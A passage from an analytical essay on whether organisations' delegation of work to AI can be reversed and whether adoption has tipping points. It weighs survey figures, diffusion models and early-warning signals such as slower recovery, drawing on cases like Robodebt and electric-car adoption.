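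Elections played a smaller role in reversing delegation than one might expect. Robodebt survived the Australian election of May 2019 and ended six months later under the same government. A change of government in 2022 led to a royal commission that established what had happened, but the scheme had ended more than two years earlier.

Rivalry between states makes delegation harder to reverse when an agency faces opponents who use AI. Phogat described attackers as already "at the gate", and Rojas wanted regulation partly as protection against Russia and China. An agency would lose some time if it went back to having people write its benefit letters, but it could lose its networks if it stopped using AI to defend them, even if it still had all its old staff.

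### Regret without reversal

Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* that it is hard to know how common reversals are. A famous company that rehires people makes a better story than one that keeps its AI for another year, which makes delegation look easier to undo than it is. But firms also hide reversals, which has the opposite effect. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that some companies would rather not admit a mistake to shareholders who had liked the job cuts.

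Surveys do not solve the problem. Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) reports that SHL's survey found nearly 20 per cent of American workers replaced by AI had been asked back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) treats the figure as a share of all the workers in the survey, which covered 1,029 employed Americans and 1,007 employed Britons. If that were true of the whole American workforce, employers would have replaced and then recalled about 30 million people, which is not credible. Hong's version is more plausible, but it may rest on very few people. If AI had replaced 5 per cent of the American respondents, only about ten would have been asked back. The survey also left out anyone who was still unemployed.

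TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure doesn't separate rehiring from regret. Illingworth cites a figure that 32 per cent of American managers had rehired for a role they cut because of AI, but this counts a manager who cut 50 jobs and refilled one the same as a manager who refilled all 50. Rehiring also may not reduce delegation. IBM is tripling its graduate hiring while an AI agent answers 94 per cent of its staff's HR questions.

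Data on regret and rehiring would be most useful if researchers measured the two separately in the same firms. Firms that regret delegating and go back show that they could, but hysteresis predicts that some firms will not go back even though they regret delegating and would not do it again. Forrester found that 55 per cent of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, but some may regret only how they treated people. Researchers could ask these employers whether they would make the same cuts today and what stops them from hiring people again.

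### One organisation at a time

Klarna, Ford and the Commonwealth Bank each changed course on delegating to AI while other firms continued to delegate. Their cases test whether one organisation can go back, but not whether its industry has two stable states.

In the high state of the invented hiring industry, many firms delegate only because their competitors do. If one of them went back to human recruiters, its competitors would still be delegating, so it would soon have a reason to delegate again. A firm that goes back permanently while its competitors keep delegating therefore probably wasn't delegating because of them. Its decision is evidence about its own adoption threshold, but not about the firms that kept delegating.

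Australia has only one national welfare agency, so ending Robodebt reversed delegation across the whole function at once. But the court ruling also changed the conditions permanently, because calculating debts from averaged income alone remained unlawful. The scheme's failure to return is therefore not evidence that low delegation is a stable state.

A better test would be a temporary suspension across an entire industry. Suppose a regulator stopped all insurers from using AI to decide claims for a year and then allowed it again, with the price and quality of the AI unchanged. If delegation has one stable level, it should return to that level, perhaps slowly. If it has two and the ban pushed it below the tipping share, most insurers should keep using human assessors after the ban ends. The regulator would have to withhold the end date until late in the year, because insurers that knew it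 might keep their AI systems ready.

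## Do the adoption figures show tipping or ordinary gradual spread?

No regulator has run such a suspension, so most of what we know about whole industries comes from surveys of how many organisations use AI. The figures start low and then climb steeply, which could happen either because adoption passed a tipping share or through ordinary diffusion.

### S-curves with one end state

The simplest model of gradual spread is logistic diffusion. If x is the fraction of organisations that use AI and users win over others at a rate r, then

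dx/dt = rx(1 − x)

In ordinary gradual spread, adoption grows slowly at first because there are few users to copy, fastest when 50 per cent of organisations have adopted, and slowly again at the end because few are left to persuade. Adoption stays at zero if there are no users, but even one user starts growth towards 100 per cent. Full adoption is therefore the only stable state, and there is no tipping share.

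When adoption follows a logistic curve, the odds, meaning the number of users per non-user, grow by the same factor every year. If adoption rises from 5 to 25 per cent in three years, the odds go from one user per 19 non-users to one per three, a factor of 1.85 a year. At the same pace, the odds take about 3.6 more years to rise ninefold to three users per non-user, which is 75 per cent adoption. Growth speeds up from 3 percentage points a year at the start to 15 at 50 per cent adoption, without any tipping.

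The Bass model, named after the marketing scholar Frank Bass, adds organisations that adopt independently of others:

dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

Here p is the rate at which non-users adopt for their own reasons, and qx is the extra rate due to existing users. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.6 a year, adoption takes 2.4 years to go from zero to 5 per cent, another 2.7 to reach 25 per cent and another 3.5 to reach 75 per cent. The only end state is again 100 per cent. If users also quit at a rate g, we subtract gx and adoption levels off lower. There is still only one such level, because growth is a quadratic in x that is positive at zero and negative at 100 per cent, so it changes sign only once in between.

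For two stable states, influence has to rise more than in proportion to the number of users. An example is

dx/dt = (0.01 + x²)(1 − x) − 0.2x

Doubling the number of users now quadruples their influence, and users give up at a rate of 20 per cent a year. Adoption is stable at 7 and at 73 per cent, and the tipping point between them is 20 per cent.

Adoption can follow an S-curve without firms influencing each other. If each firm adopts AI once it is good enough for that firm's work, and the firms' requirements follow a bell curve, steady improvement in AI produces an S-curve.

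### What the surveys count as use

The latest American figures range from 16 to 56 per cent, largely because they count different things. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, while Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers workers. Yu and colleagues score the annual reports of large listed companies in the S&P 500. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), cites payment records from Ramp, which provides business cards. For Europe, data.europa.eu publishes figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

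| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg (Census Bureau) | US businesses | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, reported December 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53%, August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | At work, daily | 16%, August 2026 |
| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 companies | In production or deeply integrated | 21%, 2025 |
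| Benaich (Ramp) | Ramp's US business clients | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| data.europa.eu (Eurostat) | EU businesses with at least ten employees | At least one AI technology | 20.0%, 2025 |

None of the business surveys covers government bodies. A country usually has only one national tax authority, so counting the agencies that use AI would be a poor measure of delegation. The share of the authority's decisions that rely on AI would be more useful.

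Small changes in a survey question can produce an apparent jump in adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses about using AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that when the Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", the share rose to about 18 per cent. A chart that ignored the change would show adoption nearly doubling within weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports a second change. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The 25.0 per cent figure probably comes from this newest wording.

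None of these figures measures how much is delegated to AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, not for simple tasks such as drafting emails, while the new one includes such tasks. A firm that has AI draft its emails and a person read them before they go out has delegated little, but it now counts the same as an insurer whose AI settles claims.

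Most use appears to be closer to the emails. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In principle, every insurer in a country could use AI without letting it decide any claims. Claims decisions could then tip to AI without changing the adoption rate.

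Yu and colleagues' top scores come closer to measuring delegation, but they partly reflect what a company sells. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has had the highest score every year since 2016.

### Acceleration that disappears in the odds

On the old Census question, AI use rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4.0 in the year to October 2025, when it reached 10 per cent. The odds of use rose by a factor of about 1.7 in both years, so the larger second increase is consistent with logistic diffusion. On the broader question, the odds have since risen by a factor of about 1.5 in just under a year.

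In an industry that had just passed a fold point, adoption would grow slowly at first and then speed up, even when measured in odds, as users gained more influence on non-users. Among the large listed companies, growth in the odds has slowed instead. The share with AI in production or deeply integrated rose from 4.9 per cent in 2022 to 10.2, 15.4 and 21.4 per cent in the following three years, so the odds rose by factors of 2.2, 1.6 and 1.5.

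Daily use of AI among workers is growing faster than occasional use. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share using AI at least a few times a year rose from 45 to 53 per cent, and the share using it daily rose from 10 to 16 per cent (the 2025 figures are from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*). The odds rose by a factor of 1.4 for occasional use and 1.7 for daily use. Occasional use may be levelling off well below 100 per cent, but one year is too short to tell.

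AI use among EU businesses accelerated suddenly after 2023. It rose only from 7.7 to 8.1 per cent between 2021 and 2023, then reached 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). A fold point could produce this pattern, but so could a much better product, and ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Because the available products improved so suddenly, the acceleration is weak evidence that adoption by some businesses led others to adopt.

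### Gaps that grow between countries

If two similar countries start on opposite sides of a tipping share, a small difference between them should grow into a large and lasting one. European countries are moving apart in percentage points. Denmark's lead over Romania grew from 24.5 points in 2024 to 36.8 in 2025.

If two countries follow the same logistic curve but one started earlier, the gap between their adoption rates also widens for a while, and closes only once the leader has few businesses left to convert. The leader's odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) stay a constant multiple of the other country's, so growth in that multiple is a better sign of divergence.

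The 2024 shares in the table are from EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*, and the 2025 shares for the same countries are from Cyprus Mail (2025). The other rows use national releases from Statistics Finland (*Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026), Destatis for Germany (*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia (*Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

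| Country | Years | Share of businesses using AI | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2024–25 | 27.6% to 42.0% | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| Sweden | 2024–25 | 25.1% to 35.0% | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Bulgaria | 2024–25 | 6.5% to 8.5% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Poland | 2024–25 | 5.9% to 8.4% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Romania | 2024–25 | 3.1% to 5.2% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Finland | 2025–26 | 38% to 55% | 17 | 2.0 |
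| Germany | 2025–26 | 26% to 37% | 11 | 1.7 |
| Latvia | 2025–26 | 12.2% to 18.5% | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Most of the divergence between countries disappears when growth is measured in odds. Romania had the lowest share in 2024, but its odds grew slightly faster than Sweden's. Latvia's odds grew almost as fast as Germany's, though Latvia started with less than half of Germany's share. At the growth rate in the worked example, Romania would be about four years behind Denmark.

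Denmark and Finland still pulled ahead while Bulgaria and Poland fell further behind, which could be the start of a split between two stable states. But Danish and Bulgarian businesses also differ in size, wages and the work they do, so AI may suit more of the Danish ones. Several more years of data would help show whether Bulgaria is merely late. That would be harder to argue if adoption there levelled off at 15 per cent while AI kept improving.

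### Do similar firms split into two groups?

If delegation to AI has two stable states, similar organisations should cluster at either low or high use, with few in between. Yu and colleagues' scores allow a rough check because they distinguish five levels of adoption within each industry.

In 2025 the largest group of companies, 45 per cent, was at the middle level, with AI in pilots or specific products. Another 18 per cent did not mention using AI, 15 per cent were exploring it, and 21 per cent were at the two higher levels. Among banks, 11 of 13 were at the middle level. Half of technology companies had the top score, but many of them sell AI, so their conditions differ from those of a bank.

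Utilities come closest to splitting into two groups. Of 31 companies, 15 did not mention using AI, only 4 were exploring it, and 11 were at the middle level. Ordinary gradual spread could produce the same pattern about halfway through, when some utilities have started and others have not. If exploration is a short stage, few companies would be in it at any one time. Two stable states would require the groups to persist, and the middle level is still far from high delegation.

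The scores are also only as reliable as the annual reports. Netflix has the lowest possible score in every year from 2016 to 2025, although its recommendations have long relied on machine learning.

### Stalls and the way down

If adoption repeatedly stalled below the same level, that would suggest a tipping point just above it. American use of AI seemed to stall in early 2026, when the Census figures stayed between 17 and 20 per cent for about five months. It then rose to 25 per cent, which Lichtenberg reports was 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

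An apparent stall among large firms looked even more convincing, but it also proved false. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use falling among American businesses with at least 250 employees. On the broader question, use in that group rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 41 per cent in October. Growth has now slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, but that slowdown may also prove temporary. A stall is good evidence of a low stable state only if it lasts for years while AI improves, and even then that may be the only stable state.

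None of these surveys can show whether adoption takes a different path down than up, because AI has not become worse or more expensive for long enough. Individual companies' scores do fall, but the falls are weak evidence that those companies used less AI. Visa scored 4 in 2020, 1 in 2021 and 2022, and 5 in 2024. Its annual reports probably stopped describing AI, since a payment network is unlikely to have given it up for two years. The cases of firms taking work back from AI are more reliable, but each concerns only one organisation.

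A large, lasting price rise would be a better test. Surveys could show whether use fell back to where it was when AI last cost that much, provided the AI had not improved in the meantime. If use stayed higher, switching costs could still be the reason.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Smooth national figures do not rule out tipping, because local markets can tip at different times and their jumps average out. Suppose an economy consists of 200 local markets, such as the tax advisers of one region. Each market stays at 5 per cent delegation until it reaches its fold point, then jumps to 85 per cent within a month. If the dates of the jumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, the national share never grows by more than 16 points a year. The logistic curve in the worked example, which has no tipping, peaks at 15 points a year.

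Adoption figures for individual markets would reveal any jumps. If markets jump, then halfway through the overall rise about half of them would be near 5 per cent and half near 85, with hardly any in between. Under gradual spread, many markets would be in the middle even if they started at different dates, because each takes 3.6 years to go from 25 to 75 per cent.

Industries in the S&P 500 show no such gap. In 13 of 23 industry groups, fewer than 15 per cent of companies had AI in production or deeply integrated in 2025. The share was between 15 and 50 per cent in eight groups and above 50 per cent in two. But these groups are too broad to settle the question. "Capital goods" includes both Boeing and a maker of water heaters, and each company's score covers everything it does, so the average would hide a jump in one function here too.

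The Census Bureau already collects data that could help, because it surveys the same businesses every 12 weeks and can see which ones start or stop using AI. For each industry and city, researchers could compare the share of non-users who start within 12 weeks with the share of businesses there that already use AI. The relationship is a straight line in the Bass model but bends upwards in the example with two stable states.

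Places where AI suits the work would have both more existing users and more businesses starting to use it, so the comparison would again have the reflection problem. Following the same industry in the same city over time would remove the lasting differences, but the researchers would still have to separate the influence of other businesses from the arrival of better models. They would also need a narrower question, such as whether AI decided any insurance claims without a person reviewing them, which would reveal more about delegation than whether insurers used AI at all.

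## Where two stable states exist, would a transition be preceded by slower recovery?

Surveys can show that an industry has jumped to high delegation only after the jump. Whether slower recovery would give earlier warning depends on the mechanism. The warning comes late under peer influence and is absent when firms are identical. In two of the skill-loss models, recovery slows even though there is no fold point. The delegation share here is the fraction of organisations or people that rely on AI, except in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where it is the fraction of one learner's tasks delegated to AI.

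### A late warning from peer influence

In the Brock–Durlauf model, suppose that organisations review their use of AI once a year on average. A small disturbance to a stable state then dies away at a yearly rate of

1 − βJ(1 − m²)

which is one minus the number of further adoptions that one more adopter induces. The table follows the low state of the earlier example, with βJ = 1.5, as AI improves. The private share is the share of organisations that would use AI without peer influence. The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size.

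| βh | Private share | Actual share | Tipping share | Recovery rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 7% | 50% | 0.61 | 1.7 years |
| 0.15 | 57.4% | 12% | 34% | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
| 0.20 | 59.9% | 18% | 25% | 0.13 | 7.6 years |
| 0.21 | 60.2% | 21% | 21% | 0 | no limit |

Recovery slows before the transition, but more than half of the fall in the recovery rate comes in the last three points of the private share. Near a fold point, the rate shrinks with the square root of the distance left to that point, so it falls fastest at the end. The high state behaves the same way if AI becomes less attractive, so slower recovery could also precede a return to human work.

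### Firms that are too alike

There is even less warning when thresholds follow Granovetter's bell curve. With a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points, the low state disappears when the average threshold falls to 25 per cent. As the average falls from 40 to 30 per cent, the recovery rate per review falls only from 0.98 to 0.81, then drops to zero over the last five points. Until the average is close to 25 per cent, very few firms have thresholds near the current level of adoption, so hardly any react to a small disturbance.

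In the lost-wages model of Banerjee and Wang, recovery does not slow before a transition if firms are identical. The tipping share is the share of firms that must automate for the whole industry to follow. While fewer firms than this have automated, each automated firm rebuilds its team at its next review. The recovery rate is therefore the rate at which firms review their choices, however close the industry is to tipping. In the central example, the tipping share is 48 per cent when AI can replace 37.5 per cent of a team, 18 per cent when it can replace 38.5 per cent, and 4 per cent when it can replace 39 per cent. In the last case, a shock that made 3 per cent of firms automate would still die away at the same rate, while one that made 5 per cent automate would spread to the whole industry.

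If firms differ, the recovery rate is the review rate multiplied by

1 − f(G(n))·G′(n)

which can fall to zero. But firms must then differ enough to give a useful warning and still be similar enough to have two stable states, which leaves little room in this example. Similarity makes a jump more likely and harder to see coming.

A change in expectations can also start a shift without changing the recovery rate, so past recoveries would give no warning of it. Suppose firms in the central example review their choice once a year, discount future profits by 5 per cent a year and can reorganise for free. By Banerjee and Wang's formula, even if every firm had a full team, they could all begin to automate because each expected the others to. This outcome is fragile, since a one-off reorganisation cost of about €4,800 on a payroll of €1 million would rule it out.

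### Skill loss and the choice of what to measure

In Lambiotte's model, AI use in a population of experts returns to zero at a rate proportional to 1 − b, where b is the benefit of AI-assisted work and expert work is worth 1. With the central settings, the rate per review is 0.8(1 − b), so recovery slows from 0.4 at b = 0.5 to 0.04 at b = 0.95. At b = 1 the expert state becomes unstable but still exists, so there is no fold point.

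The same formula applies if AI use does not erode skill. AI would still spread when b rose above 1, but people would return to unaided work as soon as b fell back below 1. A researcher who saw recovery slow down would be right to expect a shift, but would need to know how fast people relearn to tell whether it would be reversible.

If 2 per cent of choices are random, the low state does end at a fold point, where the recovery rate must reach zero.

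Huang and Vishnoi's learner has two recovery rates, one for skill and one for delegation. Near full skill and no delegation, a small skill gap y closes according to

dy/dt ≈ −y²

The smaller the gap, the more slowly it closes. A gap of 0.1 takes about 11 units of time to halve, and the next halving takes about 21. AI quality does not appear in the equation, so skill recovers just as slowly whether the AI is useless or excellent. Slow recovery of skill therefore does not indicate that a transition is approaching in this model.

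Delegation is more informative than unaided skill. Near the skilled state, delegation dies away at the rate κ(1 − θₐ)², where θₐ is the AI's skill. (Huang and Vishnoi's proof lists this rate under the unskilled state, but their general formula gives it for the skilled one.) As θₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate falls by a factor of 25, which an employer who tested only unaided skill would miss.

Ecologists have the same problem. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of young fish, adult fish and predators in which the usual signs of slower recovery appeared only in the number of young fish, and only when random disturbances affected those fish.

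### When nobody can leave

In an urn model, recovery slows simply because adoptions accumulate. After n adoptions, the recovery rate per adoption is (1 − f′(x))/(n + 1), where f′ is the slope of f. With the squared f, a small loss of share near full dominance halves only when the total number of adoptions doubles, which takes 100 more adoptions after the first 100 and 10,000 more after the first 10,000.

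A researcher can correct for this by measuring recovery per doubling of the total instead of per year. The correction matters for surveys that ask whether a firm has ever used AI, because the answers accumulate. A question about current use avoids the problem.

In a network where adoption is permanent, a failed cascade leaves its adopters in place, so there is no recovery to measure. A researcher could instead track the size of small cascades. If these cascades grew over time, the network would be becoming more sensitive, but the researcher would need to know who had adopted in response to whom.

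### When AI improves faster than organisations review it

Slower recovery is a useful warning only if the driver changes slowly. In the peer-influence example, when the private share is 57.4 per cent, the fold point is 2.8 points away and recovery takes 2.9 years. For the industry to settle between changes, the private share must rise by much less than one point a year. At 59.9 per cent, the fold point is less than half a point away and recovery takes 7.6 years, so the limit falls to about 0.05 points a year. If AI raised the private share by five points a year, the industry would go from 57.4 per cent to past the fold point in seven months, before most organisations had held one review.

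Lambiotte simulated raising the benefit of AI from 0.1 to 1.2 at different speeds. The low state disappears at the fold point, a benefit of 0.82. When the rise took about 3,700 reviews, AI use passed one half at 0.86. When it took 110 reviews, AI use passed one half only at 1.11, about 29 reviews after the low state had disappeared. Faster change also delayed the return when the benefit was lowered, with AI use falling below one half at 0.45 in the slow case and at 0.19 in the fast one.

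If people review their choice every week, the fast rise takes about two years and the slow one about 70. If organisations review theirs every year, even the fast rise takes 110 years. Real AI progress has been far quicker, with AI's score on the Remote Labor Index rising from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. A firm with yearly reviews would have reconsidered its use of AI about once in that time, and a ministry with a five-year contract probably not at all. Even allowing for cost, the benefit b is unlikely to have changed slowly for the freelance work the index covers.

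A delayed shift can leave time to respond. Suppose the private share in the peer-influence example rises suddenly from 50 to 62 per cent, just past the fold point, and stays there. Actual use then takes about 16 years to climb from 7 to 50 per cent, because it moves very slowly through the level where the stable state used to be. If the private share rises to 80 per cent instead, the climb takes about two years. In both cases, a recovery measured just before the rise would have been at the normal rate of 0.61.

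The speed of change can even decide which state a system ends up in. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 per cent of their tasks becomes an expert if the AI also has a skill of 0.5. If the AI then slowly improves to 0.8, the learner is already skilled and stays so. If the AI improves to 0.8 at once, the learner ends up delegating everything. The skilled state is stable at both levels of AI quality, and no fold point lies between them. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of methods, notes that conventional early-warning methods often miss shifts that depend on the speed of change.

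AI agents that copy one another are a partial exception. They may reconsider their choices every few seconds, so a gradual change in the information they receive would be slow by comparison. Engineers could also disturb them and measure how long they take to recover. Updates to the underlying model would still be sudden.

### Shocks, neighbours and seizures

A large enough shock can push an industry past its tipping share while its recovery rate is still high. In the first row of the peer-influence table, this would take a jump of 43 percentage points in AI use. A law that forced most insurers to automate their claims for a year could cause such a jump, and nobody could have predicted the law from the insurers' earlier behaviour.

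Random disturbances from within a system can have the same effect. Boettiger and colleagues cite a study of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that found no slowing beforehand in high-resolution ice-core data. The study attributed the changes to random variation within the climate, although later work reached a different conclusion.

A shift can also spread from neighbouring places. In some models of vegetation, this happens long before a place reaches its own fold point, so recovery across the landscape as a whole does not slow beforehand. Similarly, insurers in one region might keep human assessors indefinitely if left alone, but automate because insurers in a neighbouring region have done so and compete for the same customers.

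Warnings can also be harder to find when industries depend on one another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) models two linked systems in which a shift in one can set off a shift in the other. In some cases, only the leading system gave a warning. If repair shops automated because insurers had, the warning would have to come from data on insurers. According to the same study, a trend can also fit the data very well for a long time without continuing to a tipping point.

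The warning may not appear even in excellent data. Some researchers had proposed epileptic seizures as a candidate for critical slowing down, since they start abruptly and electrodes can record the brain for days beforehand. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) examined long recordings from 28 people. When they compared the recordings with artificial data showing what chance alone would produce, they found no evidence that variance or autocorrelation rose before 105 seizures.

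### Signals with no shift behind them

Slower recovery can also be a false alarm. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) show in *Illusions of Criticality* that it can occur in a completely stable system when influence runs mostly in one direction.

Suppose small insurers copy large ones, while the large ones pay little attention to the small. Let n and r be the deviations of large and small insurers from their usual levels of AI use. Apart from random disturbances,

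dn/dt = −αn + r/κ

dr/dt = κn − αr

where α is how strongly each group returns to its usual level and κ is how one-sided the influence is. Any disturbance eventually dies away at the rate α − 1, whatever κ is. With α = 2, this rate is 1. But if κ rises from 1 to 10, the variance of the small insurers' AI use increases about 13-fold, and so does the time over which their deviations stay correlated. A brief change among the large insurers now causes a long wave among the small ones. This looks like an approaching fold point, yet the system is no closer to losing its stability.

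This is a plausible risk for AI adoption, because small firms often follow prominent ones. Troude and colleagues also suggest a way to recognise it. In their simulation, movements in the direction that starts such waves came well before the waves. For the insurers, this means checking whether the large ones regularly move first.

Ordinary S-shaped growth can also look like slow recovery. The recovery rate describes a system that has settled, but AI use is still rising in most surveys. Suppose use follows a logistic curve and a free trial puts one industry a percentage point ahead of its old path when use is at 10 per cent. The lead grows to 2.8 points by the time use reaches 50 per cent and shrinks only after that. A researcher who treated the old path as a stable state could mistake the persistent lead for a sign of an approaching fold point.

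Choosing cases because they jumped makes false signals more likely. If researchers look back only at industries that jumped, some will have done so by chance after a run of unusual disturbances, which can itself look like rising autocorrelation. Boettiger and colleagues therefore favour fitting two models to the same data, one in which conditions are worsening and one in which they are stable, and comparing their fit. In several real and simulated ecological datasets, this detected approaching shifts better than looking for a trend in a single statistic.

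### The test on electric cars

The closest real example of such a signal in technology adoption comes from the market for used cars. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) tracked the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars on Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, from 2018 to July 2023. Five events made this share jump, including the government bringing forward its ban on new petrol cars and two spikes in fuel prices. Boulton and colleagues measured how long the share took to fall three-quarters of the way back.

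This time grew more than sixfold between the event in November 2020 and the one in June 2022. Variance and autocorrelation also rose over the whole period. In two of the cheaper price bands, autocorrelation came close to one before the share of views appeared to tip in December 2022.

The result is encouraging for the method but is weak evidence of two stable states. The five disturbances differed in kind. Interest after a government announcement can fade in days, whereas petrol can stay expensive for weeks, so the later returns may have been slower because the causes lasted longer. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the spikes break the method's assumption of purely random disturbances. They also say the statistics can rise for other reasons, so they rely on Norway's switch to electric cars as separate evidence that a tipping point exists. But gradual spread would also produce Norway's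 S-shaped growth.

A later study by a group including Lenton reports weakening resilience in the markets for petrol and diesel cars, according to CIR Magazine's *Europe and China hit 'tipping point' in shift to EVs*. The study is titled "Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles", according to the University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*. Electric cars were also getting cheaper at the time, and a falling price can weaken that resilience whether the market has one stable state or two.

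### How long a record would have to be

Daily data like Auto Trader's would not solve the problem for delegation. If continuous random disturbances hit an industry with recovery rate λ, and researchers watch it for a time T, the standard error of their estimate is about

√(2λ/T)

The precision depends on how long they watch, and measuring more often cannot reduce the error below this level. They would need about 26 years of data at each rate to separate 0.61 from 0.13 by two standard errors. But an industry whose private share rose by one point a year would go from the first row of the table to the fold point in about ten years.

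Researchers could combine data from several similar industries. Six industries watched for five years give nearly as much information as one watched for 30, provided the disturbances to each industry are independent. But new AI models reach every industry on the same day, and six industries responding to the same releases give much less information than six independent ones.

A deliberate disturbance would be quicker. Researchers could give a randomly chosen group of local markets free AI for a few months, enough to raise use by five percentage points, and compare them with other markets afterwards. In the peer-influence example, a five-point rise shrinks to 2.8 points after a year when the private share is 50 per cent, but only to 4.8 points when it is 59.9 per cent. Researchers could repeat the trial every year in new markets, and if more of the rise remained after a year each time, that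 would show that recovery was slowing. They would also need to check whether firms kept the AI because other firms used it or because they had learned during the trial that it worked. The trials would have to be small, because at a private share of 59.9 per cent, raising use by eight points would tip the market.
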